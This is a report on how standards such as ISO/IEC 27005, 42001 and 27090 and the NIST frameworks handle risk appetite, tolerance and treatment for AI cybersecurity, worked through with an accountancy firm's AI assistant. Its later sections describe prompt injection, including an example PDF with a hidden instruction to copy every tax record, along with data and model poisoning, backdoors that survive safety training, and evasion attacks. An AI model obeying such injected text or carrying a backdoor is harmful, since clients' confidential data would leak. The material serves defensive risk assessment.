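# Risk appetite, risk assessment and risk treatment for the cybersecurity of AI systems in standards

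## What does it mean to manage risk by a standard?

Risk management means deciding what could go wrong, how bad it would be, what to do about it and when to stop. A standard is a document in which experts, working through a recognised body, agree on a common way of doing a job. A risk management standard therefore gives a bank in Madrid and a hospital in Oslo the same procedure to follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the best-known ones for information security. They and several other bodies have recently written versions for artificial intelligence.

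These texts provide a sequence of steps and a vocabulary, but mostly leave it to the organisation to decide how much risk is too much. ISO 31000 sets out the general model, which is meant for any type of risk in any sector. ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO/IEC, 2022) applies that model to information security. The steps are easiest to follow with an example more familiar than a neural network.

### Once round the cycle with a stolen laptop

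Take an accountancy firm whose staff travel with laptops full of client tax records. Sooner or later somebody will steal one on a train.

The firm first establishes its context, meaning which offices and systems it will examine, which laws and contracts bind it, and what it is trying to achieve. Then it writes down its *risk criteria*, which it will use to judge whether a risk matters. These criteria reflect its *risk appetite*, the amount and type of risk it is willing to pursue or retain. One criterion might be that the theft of a single device must never expose client records. It helps to write the criteria down early, because almost any risk starts to look acceptable once the firm knows how much it would cost to fix.

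The next step is identification, which means finding and describing the risks. An *asset* is anything of value to the organisation. ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of security measures, separates primary assets (information and business activities) from the supporting assets they rely on, such as hardware, software and staff (ISO/IEC, 2022). The tax records are a primary asset and the laptop is a supporting one, which is why losing a cheap laptop can be expensive. A *threat* is a potential cause of a security incident, here the thief. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, here the unencrypted disk. The firm combines these into a scenario in which someone takes the bag, reads the disk and sells the records, and the clients sue. It also names a risk owner, a person who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to deal with it.

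The formal definition of *risk* is more abstract: the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be positive or negative, although ISO/IEC note that in information security it is usually negative. They also describe risk more practically as the potential for threats to exploit the vulnerabilities of an asset and so harm the organisation. Every element of this description must be present, so if the disk is encrypted, the same thief gets the hardware but very little else.

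In the analysis step, the firm works out how likely the scenario is and what its consequences would be, and combines the two into a level of risk. ISO/IEC chose the word "likelihood" over "probability" because English speakers tend to hear "probability" as a mathematical term. Likelihood can be a rough verbal judgement or a frequency calculated from ten years of lost-property reports. In the evaluation step, the firm compares the level of risk with the criteria, and the unencrypted laptop fails. The firm then decides whether it knows enough to choose a remedy. If it doesn't, it repeats the process with a different scope or better expertise.

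If it does, the firm moves to *risk treatment*. It could keep laptops in the office, buy insurance or accept the risk, but it decides to encrypt the disks. Encryption is a *control*, a measure that maintains or changes a risk. The matching *control objective* is a statement of what the control is for, such as "nobody who steals a laptop can read what is on it". This distinction is useful because several controls can serve one objective and any of them can fail. ISO/IEC also distinguish between a security policy, which can only maintain risk, and compliance with the policy, which can change it. If the firm's policy requires encryption, the risk changes only when staff encrypt their disks.

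The risk that remains after treatment is the *residual risk*. The firm still loses the machine and any work since the last backup, and a thief might snatch the laptop while it is unlocked. Residual risk can also include risks that nobody identified, so the person who accepts it is partly accepting unknown risks. The second decision is whether the residual risk is low enough to accept. If it is too high, the firm tries further treatment or repeats some of the assessment. Otherwise it makes an informed decision to take the risk, which is called *risk acceptance*.

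Accepted risks remain under monitoring and review, and ISO/IEC describe two cycles for this. In the strategic cycle, an organization reviews its assets, threats and goals at long intervals or after a major change. In the faster operational cycle, it updates particular scenarios and their treatment. The organization also consults the people affected at every step, though in the ISO vocabulary this means that they can influence a decision but don't share in making it.

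### The same cycle with a model in it

The steps are the same for an AI system, but the assets are less familiar. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which developers adjust a program until it performs well on many examples, rather than writing out rules. Those examples are the *training data*. The adjustment produces the *model weights*, often billions of numbers, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. *Inference* is the use of the finished model on new input, as when a spam filter scores an incoming message.

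An attacker can target any of these, whether by tampering with the training data, stealing the weights, or sending a carefully built input at inference time. So far this resembles the laptop example, with more places that need security controls.

The resemblance between an AI system and the laptop is weaker when it comes to risk treatment. Disk encryption is a well-understood fix for a well-understood weakness, and machine learning has fewer such fixes. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, point out that a machine learning system cannot reach 100% in both precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it catches). It will sometimes be wrong, and it is hard to know in advance when. They add that training sets can be too large for people to check by hand,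 so they may contain deliberate tampering alongside ordinary mistakes. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a European draft on AI security, acknowledges in its introduction that nobody can fully eliminate the risks specific to AI. Residual risk is therefore a much bigger part of the decision than it was for the laptop, where little remained.

### Requirements, guidance and law

People say "we follow the standard" about documents that differ widely in how binding they are. The quickest way to tell is to look at the verbs. ISO/IEC 27000 (ISO/IEC, 2018), the overview of the information security family of standards, uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An auditor can check whether an organisation has met the requirements.

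ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard in that family that sets the requirements (ISO/IEC, 2026). They cover an *information security management system*, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews that keep the cycle going over time. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) counts 38 controls under nine control objectives in the standard's annex. According to Dhiman, certification is voluntary, an accredited body carries out the audit, and the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

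Guidance has no such requirements, so an organisation can follow it but can't be certified against it. ISO/IEC 27005 is guidance, and so is ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, which copies the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds remarks on AI in places. In the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the entries for the first three principles of risk management all read "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". Much of managing AI risk is the same as managing any other risk. The newest guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, is more specific. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026 to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate attacks unique to AI systems. According to IsecT (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen kinds of attack.

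The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary frameworks. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST offers no certificate for it. Voluntary frameworks can still have legal effect. As Dhiman recounts, Colorado's original AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

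A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce in support of a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Adoption as a European Standard (EN) isn't enough to create this presumption. CEN approved ISO/IEC 23894 as a European Standard in February 2024, and the national bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it, but its text is unchanged and it is still guidance.

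### Whose risk, and what the certificate covers

A second distinction, between assessing an organisation and assessing a product, causes more trouble in practice. ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 apply to organisations. A 42001 certificate tells a customer that an auditor found the holder's processes in order, but nothing directly about whether a particular chatbot resists attack. The EU's AI Act instead places duties on AI systems and on the companies that sell or use them. Dhiman concludes that a voluntary certificate and legal conformity are not interchangeable, even when a comparison table matches their clauses. That seems right, as the laptop example shows. Its manufacturer and the accountancy firm would both call their work a risk assessment, but the manufacturer has to ask whether the battery could burn a customer, while the firm asks what a theft would do to its own business.

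The two also use the word "risk" differently. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which leaves out positive effects and doesn't refer to anyone's objectives. In a note in the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, CEN-CENELEC warn that such differences often cause confusion. Another European draft, prEN 18228, deals with product risk. Its scope, as given on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes the management of risk faced by organisations. For the accountancy firm's clients, ISO 31000 counts harm to them to the extent that the firm's objectives, or the laws and contracts binding it, make that harm relevant, whereas the AI Act's definition includes the harm regardless of the firm's objectives or obligations.

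ISO/IEC 27000 used to be the glossary for the whole information security family of standards, but the foreword to the July 2026 edition calls it "no longer a terminology document" (ISO/IEC, 2026). *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* reports that 65 definitions were removed and 12 kept. ISO/IEC 27005 still refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000 for terms it doesn't define itself. The definition of a control objective used above comes from the superseded 2018 edition. A separate vocabulary, ISO 31073, covers general risk terms and is still in print (ISO, 2022).

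### The documents and where they stand

Several of the texts are still in draft or may be revised. ISO closed comments on a draft third edition of ISO 31000 on 1 March 2026, and in July ISO/IEC registered a proposal to revise 27005. The two European drafts went out for enquiry, the public comment stage, on 7 May. National timetables differ. In Germany, DIN (2026) set a deadline of 15 July for comments on prEN 18282 and scheduled a comment window until 11 November for prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that allows publication without the usual formal vote if an enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version.

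| Document | Body | Date | Kind | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | ISO | 2018 | Guidance on any risk | Published; third edition in draft |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC | 2022 | Certifiable requirements for an organisation | Published |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | ISO/IEC | 2022 | Guidance on information security risk | Published; revision proposed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | 2023 | Certifiable requirements for an organisation using or making AI | Published |
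| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC | 2023 | Guidance on AI risk | Published; European adoption 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC | 2026 | Guidance on attacks on AI | Published 14 October |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | 2023 | Voluntary framework | Published; NIST is revising it |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | 2025 | Voluntary; applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI | Preliminary draft issued December 2025 |
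| EN 304 223 | ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body | 2025 | European Standard on AI security | Published |
| prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC | 2026 | Intended harmonised standard on AI risk management | Draft; enquiry opened 7 May |
| prEN 18282 | CEN-CENELEC | 2026 | Intended harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity | Draft; enquiry opened 7 May |

### How much counts as cybersecurity?

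The table mixes documents on AI security with documents on AI risk in general, and the border between them is disputed. Bezombes and colleagues set out two ways to draw it. In the narrow, traditional view, security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of assets. Confidentiality fails when someone unauthorised reads the data, integrity when someone improperly alters it, and availability when the people entitled to use it can't. The stolen laptop is a failure of confidentiality and availability. For AI, the three failures would be copied weights, doctored training data and a service knocked offline.

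The broad view adds what the ENISA report calls trustworthiness: data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability. Bezombes and colleagues adopt the narrow view for their own analysis but argue that trustworthiness cannot be ignored, because it and security depend on each other. A person overseeing an AI system for everyday faults is also the one likely to notice when an attack makes it behave oddly. Records of where the data came from help people improve a model and also find poisoned data.

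The argument is persuasive, and a spam filter shows where the narrow view of security is hard to apply. Suppose a spammer finds that an odd spelling gets messages past the filter. Nobody has read a secret or changed a file, and the service is running normally. "Integrity" could be stretched to cover the filter's output, but the usual integrity protections, such as access rights and checksums, would not stop the spammer. The weakness is in how the model responds to unusual input, which is a robustness problem. But if security includes everything that makes an AI system trustworthy, the security team also becomes responsible for fairness and explanations, and its risk assessment may become too broad to finish.

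Committees have tended to settle this by dividing the work. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that one European committee handled the narrow view and the AI committee handled the extended one, and they warned that the two might deal with trustworthiness separately. ISO and IEC divide the work similarly. Their security subcommittee prepared ISO/IEC 27090, and their AI subcommittee prepared ISO/IEC 23894. The European draft on AI cybersecurity comes from a working group inside the European AI committee, and the group's name includes "joint standardization".

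## How does an organisation decide how much AI security risk to accept?

The accountancy firm with the stolen laptop had an easy decision, because everyone agreed that client records must not leak and encryption is cheap. Suppose the partners now buy an AI assistant that reads client files, drafts tax returns and sends emails. It will sometimes make mistakes, and somebody will eventually try to trick it. The partners discuss these risks and record in the minutes that the firm has "a low appetite for AI risk". A security assessor then has to decide whether the assistant may open PDFs that arrive by email, and can't work out the answer from that statement.

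The standards fill this gap with three kinds of statement, each more specific than the last. Risk appetite is a broad statement from the top of the organisation. *Risk tolerance* is a specific, usually measurable limit that applies the appetite to one activity or system. *Risk acceptance criteria* are the written rules an assessor uses to judge whether a particular risk is acceptable. When this works, the assessor can trace a yes-or-no decision about a PDF back to something the partners agreed. Setting the tolerance is the hard part because someone has to turn a general statement that everyone accepts into a specific limit that people can breach.

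### ISO's definitions and NIST's

ISO defines risk appetite by the risk an organisation is willing to "pursue or retain". NIST's guidance on the subject is the IR 8286 series, which explains how to fit cybersecurity into *enterprise risk management* (ERM), the practice of looking at all of an organisation's significant risks together, including financial and legal ones. The main report, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, revised December 2025), defines appetite as the types and amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of value. It also states that the most senior leaders set this appetite, citing the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which gives federal agencies their management rules.

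These definitions are similar, but ISO's doesn't specify who sets the risk appetite. A bigger difference is how opportunity is treated. ISO's word "pursue" suggests that an organisation might take a risk for gain, but ISO/IEC 27005 excludes that option for information security, where a security team can only avoid, reduce, share or retain a risk. Under that standard, others decide to buy the assistant, and the security team has to take that decision as given. Quinn and colleagues want organisations to discuss opportunities alongside risks, and they cite an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 that calls for this. Their approach seems better for AI, because a board that hears only about the dangers of an assistant has no reason to accept any of them.

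Sources differ on how to define risk tolerance. ISO/IEC 27005 defines appetite and risk criteria but has no entry for tolerance. Quinn and colleagues give two definitions. One, from an older ISO vocabulary, is the readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. The other, from OMB, is "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives". The OMB definition suits an assistant that goes offline for an hour or misfiles a few invoices, since the firm can decide how far below target it is prepared to fall. A leaked tax record is not a variation around a target, so the firm has to ask whether it could bear the leak at all. An AI system can cause both kinds of problem, so its owner will probably need a limit for each.

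An older NIST guide, SP 800-39 (2011), uses "risk tolerance" to cover both appetite and tolerance. The OMB wording above comes from a 2016 circular. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), OMB updated that circular in 2026, so a federal agency should check its own statements against the current text.

### Who sets the limits

The companion report, 8286A, has the worked examples. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), as it is titled, divides an enterprise into three levels. Senior leaders declare the risk appetite, though they may delegate the cybersecurity statements to a chief information security officer. Managers of business units or departments usually interpret the appetite as tolerances. System owners and security officers then turn the tolerances into requirements for confidentiality,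 integrity and availability, and choose controls to meet them. A tolerance must always be more specific than the appetite and stay within it. Laws and regulations can also influence where a tolerance is set.

Quinn and colleagues illustrate this with five invented organisations, none of which uses AI:

| Organisation | Appetite | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Global retailer | Keep disruption of customer-facing websites to a minimum | Regional managers may permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers |
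| Government agency | Protect mission-critical systems from known vulnerabilities | Staff must patch critical software flaws (severity score 10) in those systems within 14 days of discovery |
| Internet provider | Low appetite for missing the service levels agreed with customers | Staff must apply patches by the deadline, but must test them well and keep availability at agreed levels |
| University | Expects to lose some student laptops; no appetite for losing sensitive data | Up to 10% of laptops may go missing, if and only if the university bans sensitive data from them |
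| Healthcare provider | Low appetite for exposure through poor access control or authentication | All critical healthcare applications must require more than one proof of identity; some devices may lag behind |

The university's pair is the best of these because readers can see the reasoning. Preventing every loss would probably cost more than the laptops are worth, so the university tolerates losses, and the condition about sensitive data protects what it cares about most. The accountancy firm reasoned similarly when it encrypted its disks.

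The others have gaps that are useful to examine before writing limits for AI. The retailer's limit doesn't restrict how often outages may happen, so a website that failed for four hours every afternoon could comply. The agency's leaders want protection from known vulnerabilities in general, but the tolerance covers only those with the maximum score, so a flaw rated 9.8 has no deadline. The internet provider's statement contains no figures and depends on deadlines and service levels set elsewhere. It does cover a real conflict, since rushing a patch can cause the outage that the patch was supposed to prevent. The main report has a sixth pair, about email. The appetite is for service during "the large majority of a 24-hour period", and the tolerance is no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours, which is strict for the working day but sets no limit outside it.

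An organisation can check a risk limit by asking how somebody could obey it and still do the damage its leaders were worried about. This is a better check than whether the limit includes a number, even though a number makes a limit look testable.

The limit starts to affect spending at lower levels of the organisation. Quinn and colleagues describe a retailer whose website owner asks the local power company how often the electricity has failed, to decide whether a backup generator is worth buying. The team then does the same for the internet connection, using the telecoms provider's record. The board said only that customers associate the company with reliability, and someone two levels below it decides whether to order the generator.

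### When a risk is over the limit

The NIST reports use the word *exposure* for what ISO calls the level of risk. The practitioner compares the exposure with the tolerance, and the organisation may accept the risk if the exposure is within that limit. Tolerance in the NIST reports therefore serves the same purpose as acceptance criteria in the ISO standards, and an organisation that follows both can sensibly write a single set of limits.

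If the exposure is over the limit, the practitioner looks for controls to reduce it or a way to share it, such as insurance or an outside firm that handles card payments. If nothing brings the risk within the limit, Quinn and colleagues have the practitioner negotiate with the managers who set the tolerance. The managers might impose stricter security requirements or change the tolerance. If no affordable treatment exists and the risk is still unacceptable, the organisation has to avoid it, perhaps by redesigning the system. Quinn and colleagues expect this to be rare.

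Negotiations over loosening a risk limit may be less rare with AI, because many weaknesses in a model have no patch. An assistant that reads strangers' documents and can also send email is likely to lead to one, and the manager involved may well be the person who wants the assistant running by the end of the month. Negotiation can be reasonable, since a limit written before anyone understood the system may be a bad one. But only the rule that tolerance must stay inside the appetite stops a manager from loosening the limit indefinitely. A statement such as "a low appetite for AI risk" is too vague to enforce that rule, because it doesn't exclude any particular risk, though the vagueness is also what made it easy to agree on.

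### How the results get back to the board

The organisation reports the results upwards in a *risk register*, a running record of its known risks. Quinn and colleagues offer a template with twelve columns, including a description of the scenario, its likelihood, impact and exposure, the chosen response and its cost, the risk owner and the current status. A longer record holds the assumptions and history that don't fit in a table row.

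Each important system has its own risk register. Managers combine these registers, using common categories and scales so that the entries are comparable, and pass the result up. The cybersecurity entries then join the financial, legal and other risks in one enterprise register. Senior leaders prioritise the risks in that register to produce the *enterprise risk profile*, which they use to decide where to direct money and attention. Between reviews, the organisation monitors *key risk indicators*, measurements that show when a system is getting close to its limit.

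Managers who see the combined risks may then tighten a tolerance because several modest risks add up to too much, or relax one because things have gone well and the money would do more good elsewhere. Leaders can revise the appetite in the same way. Looking at combined risk matters a great deal for AI. Five offices might each run an assistant that is within its own limit, while all five depend on the same supplier's model and would fail to the same attack at once. Quinn and colleagues recommend separate entries for such combinations, though someone has to notice the connection before adding one. In their example, a website outage and a help desk outage each have an entry, and the possibility of both at once may need a third.

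The template has a column for exposure but none for tolerance, so a director can see the size of a risk but not the limit set for it. Quinn and colleagues mention that an organisation might also record its target for the remaining risk. For AI systems that addition seems close to essential, because without it the summary doesn't show that a limit has been renegotiated. In the companion report, Quinn and colleagues do warn that leaders need to hear about risks the organisation has accepted only implicitly, including those it accepts by adjusting a tolerance.

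### What the frameworks require

ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is the standard that auditors check organisations against. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to establish and maintain risk criteria, which must include criteria for accepting risks and for performing assessments. The organisation must compare its analysed risks with these criteria, rank the risks for treatment and keep documented information about the process. The clause does not use the words "appetite" or "tolerance" and sets no level of acceptable risk, so a firm could write very generous criteria and still conform.

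The clause does discourage vague criteria, because it requires repeated assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Two assessors given only "low appetite for AI risk" will probably disagree about the PDFs, so the phrase would be a poor criterion even to an auditor with no opinion about AI. Every later judgement depends on the criteria, but the matching guidance in clause 6.4 of ISO/IEC 27005 has only about two pages on acceptance criteria and another two on criteria for carrying out the assessment.

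NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 covers risk appetite, which ISO/IEC 27001 leaves out. Under its outcome GV.RM-02, an organisation establishes statements of risk appetite and tolerance, communicates them and keeps them up to date. The wider category adds that people use the statements "to support operational risk decisions". The accountancy firm's minutes would not meet that condition. The framework leaves the content of the statements to the organisation.

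NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) likewise leaves users to set their own risk tolerance, because NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector and for any use of AI. An error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could kill someone in a hospital. The drawback is that a company can work through all four of the framework's functions and still have to set the limit itself.

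NIST has begun to replace that version. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which bears on risk tolerance. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The draft keeps the same four functions.

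The new term also appears in NIST's work on enterprise risk. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from October, extends the register method to all technology risk, and NIST lists super intelligence among the disciplines it covers, alongside privacy and supply chains. The revision has more on *risk capacity*, which usually means the most an organisation could lose and survive, and is a useful check on appetite. A large bank can have a low appetite for a data leak and still absorb one, whereas the first lawsuit might close a ten-person accountancy firm.

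None of these documents gives a number for how much risk is acceptable, so the organisation has to choose one. It has less freedom to choose when the risk falls on people outside the organisation, which is the kind of risk the European draft prEN 18228 addresses.

### Rewriting "a low appetite for AI risk"

The partners can start, as the university did, by saying what they are willing to lose. A better appetite statement would be, "We want the assistant to save drafting time, and we accept errors that a reviewer can catch. We have no appetite for showing one client's data to another, or for acting in a client's name without approval." This statement contains no figures, but it rules out specific outcomes, and a manager can derive tolerances from it. The figures in this table are illustrative.

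| Subject | Tolerance | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data the model may see | The assistant may open only the files of the client whose case the employee is working on. No client data goes into training. | Each month a tester tries 50 times to obtain another client's records, and each quarter somebody checks the training data. One success or one client file is a breach. |
| Actions without approval | The assistant may read, draft and save. A named employee approves every email to an outsider and every tax filing. | Each week the security team matches outgoing emails and filings against approvals. One unmatched item is a breach. |
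| Time to withdraw the model | Staff can switch the assistant off in every office within 30 minutes of an order, at any hour, and the firm can work without it for five days. | The firm holds two unannounced drills a year, one of them at night. |

The limit on data reduces the harm from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in a model's input, directly or inside a document it reads, to make it act against its intended use. A PDF might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to copy out every tax record the assistant can find. If the assistant can reach all the firm's files, the firm is relying on the model to ignore the instruction. Ordinary access rights can keep other clients' files out of reach even if the model follows it. Training needs its own rule because access rights can't help once developers have trained a model on every client's records.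 No setting reliably hides what the model learned from one client's records.

The limit on actions applies because the assistant is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that acts through other software as well as producing text. Approving every action will be too slow for some businesses, so a shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to €50 without approval. The limit also needs a daily total, because the agent could issue a thousand such refunds in an hour. Where approval is required, an employee who faces 300 requests a day will start approving them without reading, and the weekly check would still show a perfect match. The time people spend on each approval would therefore be a good risk indicator.

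Withdrawal replaces the patching in the agency's example. A 14-day deadline for installing a fix assumes that a fix exists. When a supplier can't quickly repair a weakness in a model, the fastest response left may be to switch the model off or go back to an earlier version. The five days without the assistant matter as much as the 30 minutes, because a firm that can't work without its model will hesitate to withdraw it. Like the retailer's limit, this one has a gap, because the clock starts when the order is given and nothing limits how long the firm may take to give it. It would help to name a person who can give the order at any hour and to add a second time limit that starts at discovery.

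None of the three limits covers how often an attacker may fool the model. A firm can check access rights and time a drill, but a result such as "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" depends on which attacks the tester thought of, and a real attacker can choose others. The rate is still worth tracking as a warning sign. The firm would need to retest all three limits whenever the supplier changes the model. As NIST notes in its AI framework, the data behind an AI system can change significantly and unexpectedly, affecting how the system works in ways that are hard to understand.

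The assessor can now test whether hidden instructions in the PDFs could make the assistant open another client's file or send something without approval. If the tests show that they can't, the assessor can let the assistant read the PDFs. An attacker might still corrupt the draft return of the client who sent the file. The partners accepted only errors that a reviewer would catch, so the assessor would have to judge whether a reviewer would catch this.

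The limits also make the assistant less useful. If it is confined to one client's files, it can't tell the partners which of their clients a new tax rule affects, and some partner will want that. The firm would then have to knowingly choose between the feature and the limit.

### Does an organisation have an appetite at all?

Some scholars think the whole idea is mistaken. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite was part of the "intellectual failure" at the heart of the financial crisis. He also rejected the claim that ERM replaces separate departmental views of risk with one joint view, which most practitioners accept, according to the management blog Eight to Late (2012).

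One criticism is that people treat risk appetite as a single quantity that an organisation has. A sales director may want an AI assistant released within days while the security lead would rather not release it at all, and no single figure describes both positions. Power wanted boards to see appetite as the outcome of a continuing process in which values count as much as metrics. Marshall et al. (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, object to the metaphor of appetite. They argue that when managers use a dominant metaphor to shape behaviour, it encourages people to accept all the reasoning behind it without examining any.

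The NIST reports answer the complaint about a single number fairly well. Quinn and colleagues allow appetite to be qualitative, expect separate statements for each kind of risk, and have leaders revise them as results come in. ISO's definition also covers both the amount and the type of risk. The university in the NIST example sets two appetites in one statement, which is relaxed about laptops but allows no exceptions for sensitive data. But revising limits in response to a risk register is narrower than the argument about values that Power had in mind. Two partners in a firm could sign the same tolerance even if one thinks client confidentiality is a duty and the other thinks it is a cost, and they would disagree the first time confidentiality became expensive.

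Power's other criticism, that ERM is a paper exercise, is harder to answer. He wrote that it follows the "logic of the audit trail" and stays within existing boundaries when it should address how risks connect. He concluded that, at worst, the security it provides is illusory. A risk register is an audit trail, and filling in its twelve columns does not change which files an AI assistant can open. Quinn and colleagues concede part of this, writing that many enterprises don't communicate their cybersecurity risk guidance in consistent, repeatable ways.

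Still, Power's paper is an essay prompted by a banking crisis, and it offers no measurements showing that organisations do better without appetite statements. Its criticism also applies more strongly to vague statements than to limits that are tested every month, because people can see when those limits are breached. A firm can check its records to see whether any limit has ever delayed a launch or changed a design. If none has after several years and many AI systems, Power's criticism probably applies to that firm.

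He also suggested looking for a better approach in business continuity management, the planning an organisation does to keep working through a disruption. The withdrawal drill is an example. To pass it, the firm has to show that it can switch the assistant off at night and still file its clients' returns on time, whether or not anyone predicted the attack.

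## Which threats and vulnerabilities must an assessment of an AI system cover?

The accountancy firm can rehearse switching its assistant off without predicting any particular attack, but it needs to know what somebody might attack and how they would reach it before it can set access rights or question a supplier. It finds this out in the identification step of the cycle, which takes longer for an AI system than it did for the laptop.

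### What there is to attack

Suppose the assistant is built in the usual way. An AI company trained a general-purpose language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet (*pre-training*). A software supplier then trained the model further on a few thousand tax letters and worked examples (*fine-tuning*). When an employee asks a question, the supplier's software sends the model one long piece of text containing the supplier's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), followed by the question and any relevant passages it finds in the firm's files. Adding passages this way is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model can also use tools to search the file store, draft emails and prepare tax filings.

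The assessor therefore has to list the data from both rounds of training, the weights, the prompts, the retrieved documents, and the tools along with their passwords and permissions. The list also has to include ordinary infrastructure, such as servers, staff accounts and software libraries, because an intruder with an administrator's password can attack the system without knowing anything about machine learning.

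The firm owns only some of these assets. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. It adds that a large training set may be only a list of links to other people's servers, so in most cases nobody controls all of it. The assessor should still list all of these assets and name an owner for each. If the owner is a supplier, the firm can ask questions and negotiate contract terms, but it can't inspect or repair the asset itself.

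The same asset can also matter differently to different owners. The weights are the AI company's main product, but for the firm they are a supporting asset, like the laptop. The firm still needs to protect its client records most.

### The main attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by life-cycle stage and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. This report uses the usual security term, "confidentiality", where they write "privacy".

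| Attack | Asset | Weakness | Stage | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Pre-training or fine-tuning data | The model learns from false examples as readily as from true ones | Training | Integrity, sometimes availability |
| Model poisoning | Weights or training code | Buyers can't read a model's behaviour from its weights | Training or supply | Integrity, sometimes availability |
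| Evasion | The model's decisions | The model relies on patterns that people don't notice | Use | Integrity |
| Data extraction | Training data, prompts, retrieved documents | The model memorises text and can repeat it | Use | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Weights and design | Answers reveal something about the model that produced them | Use | Confidentiality |
| Direct prompt injection | Prompts, tools and the limits on the model's use | The user's text can override the developer's instructions | Use | Integrity or confidentiality |
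| Indirect prompt injection | Retrieved documents and tools | Data and instructions reach the model as one text | Use | Any of the three |
| Denial of service | Computing capacity | Some inputs take far more work than others | Use | Availability |

*Data poisoning* means manipulating a model's training data to change its behaviour. Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse, and ordinary accuracy tests usually catch it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only in cases the attacker has chosen. The attacker can also plant a *backdoor*, which has no effect until a particular pattern appears in the input. Accuracy tests will probably miss both targeted poisoning and backdoors, because the model behaves normally on other inputs.

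Poisoning attacks are hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Vassilev and colleagues list as real cases Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day, Gmail's spam filter, and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from what strangers sent them. The assessor should therefore ask the supplier whether the assistant learns from the firm's corrections or its clients' documents.

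In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the model itself. For a firm that buys its AI, the most likely route is the supply chain: an attacker releases a useful free model containing a backdoor, and a supplier builds a product on it. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning and further safety training. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they can often audit open-source code. A supplier's statement that it tested the model is weak evidence against a backdoor, but a record of where the weights came from is useful.

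*Evasion* uses an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a model behaves wrongly. Stickers on a road sign have fooled image classifiers, and specially printed spectacle frames have fooled facial recognition. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can calculate the alteration. An attacker who can only query the model and see its outputs can often find one too, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods.

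Most attackers seem to use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring. ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. If the firm uses a model to spot forged receipts, its assessor should consider badly lit photographs before attacks that require a graphics card.

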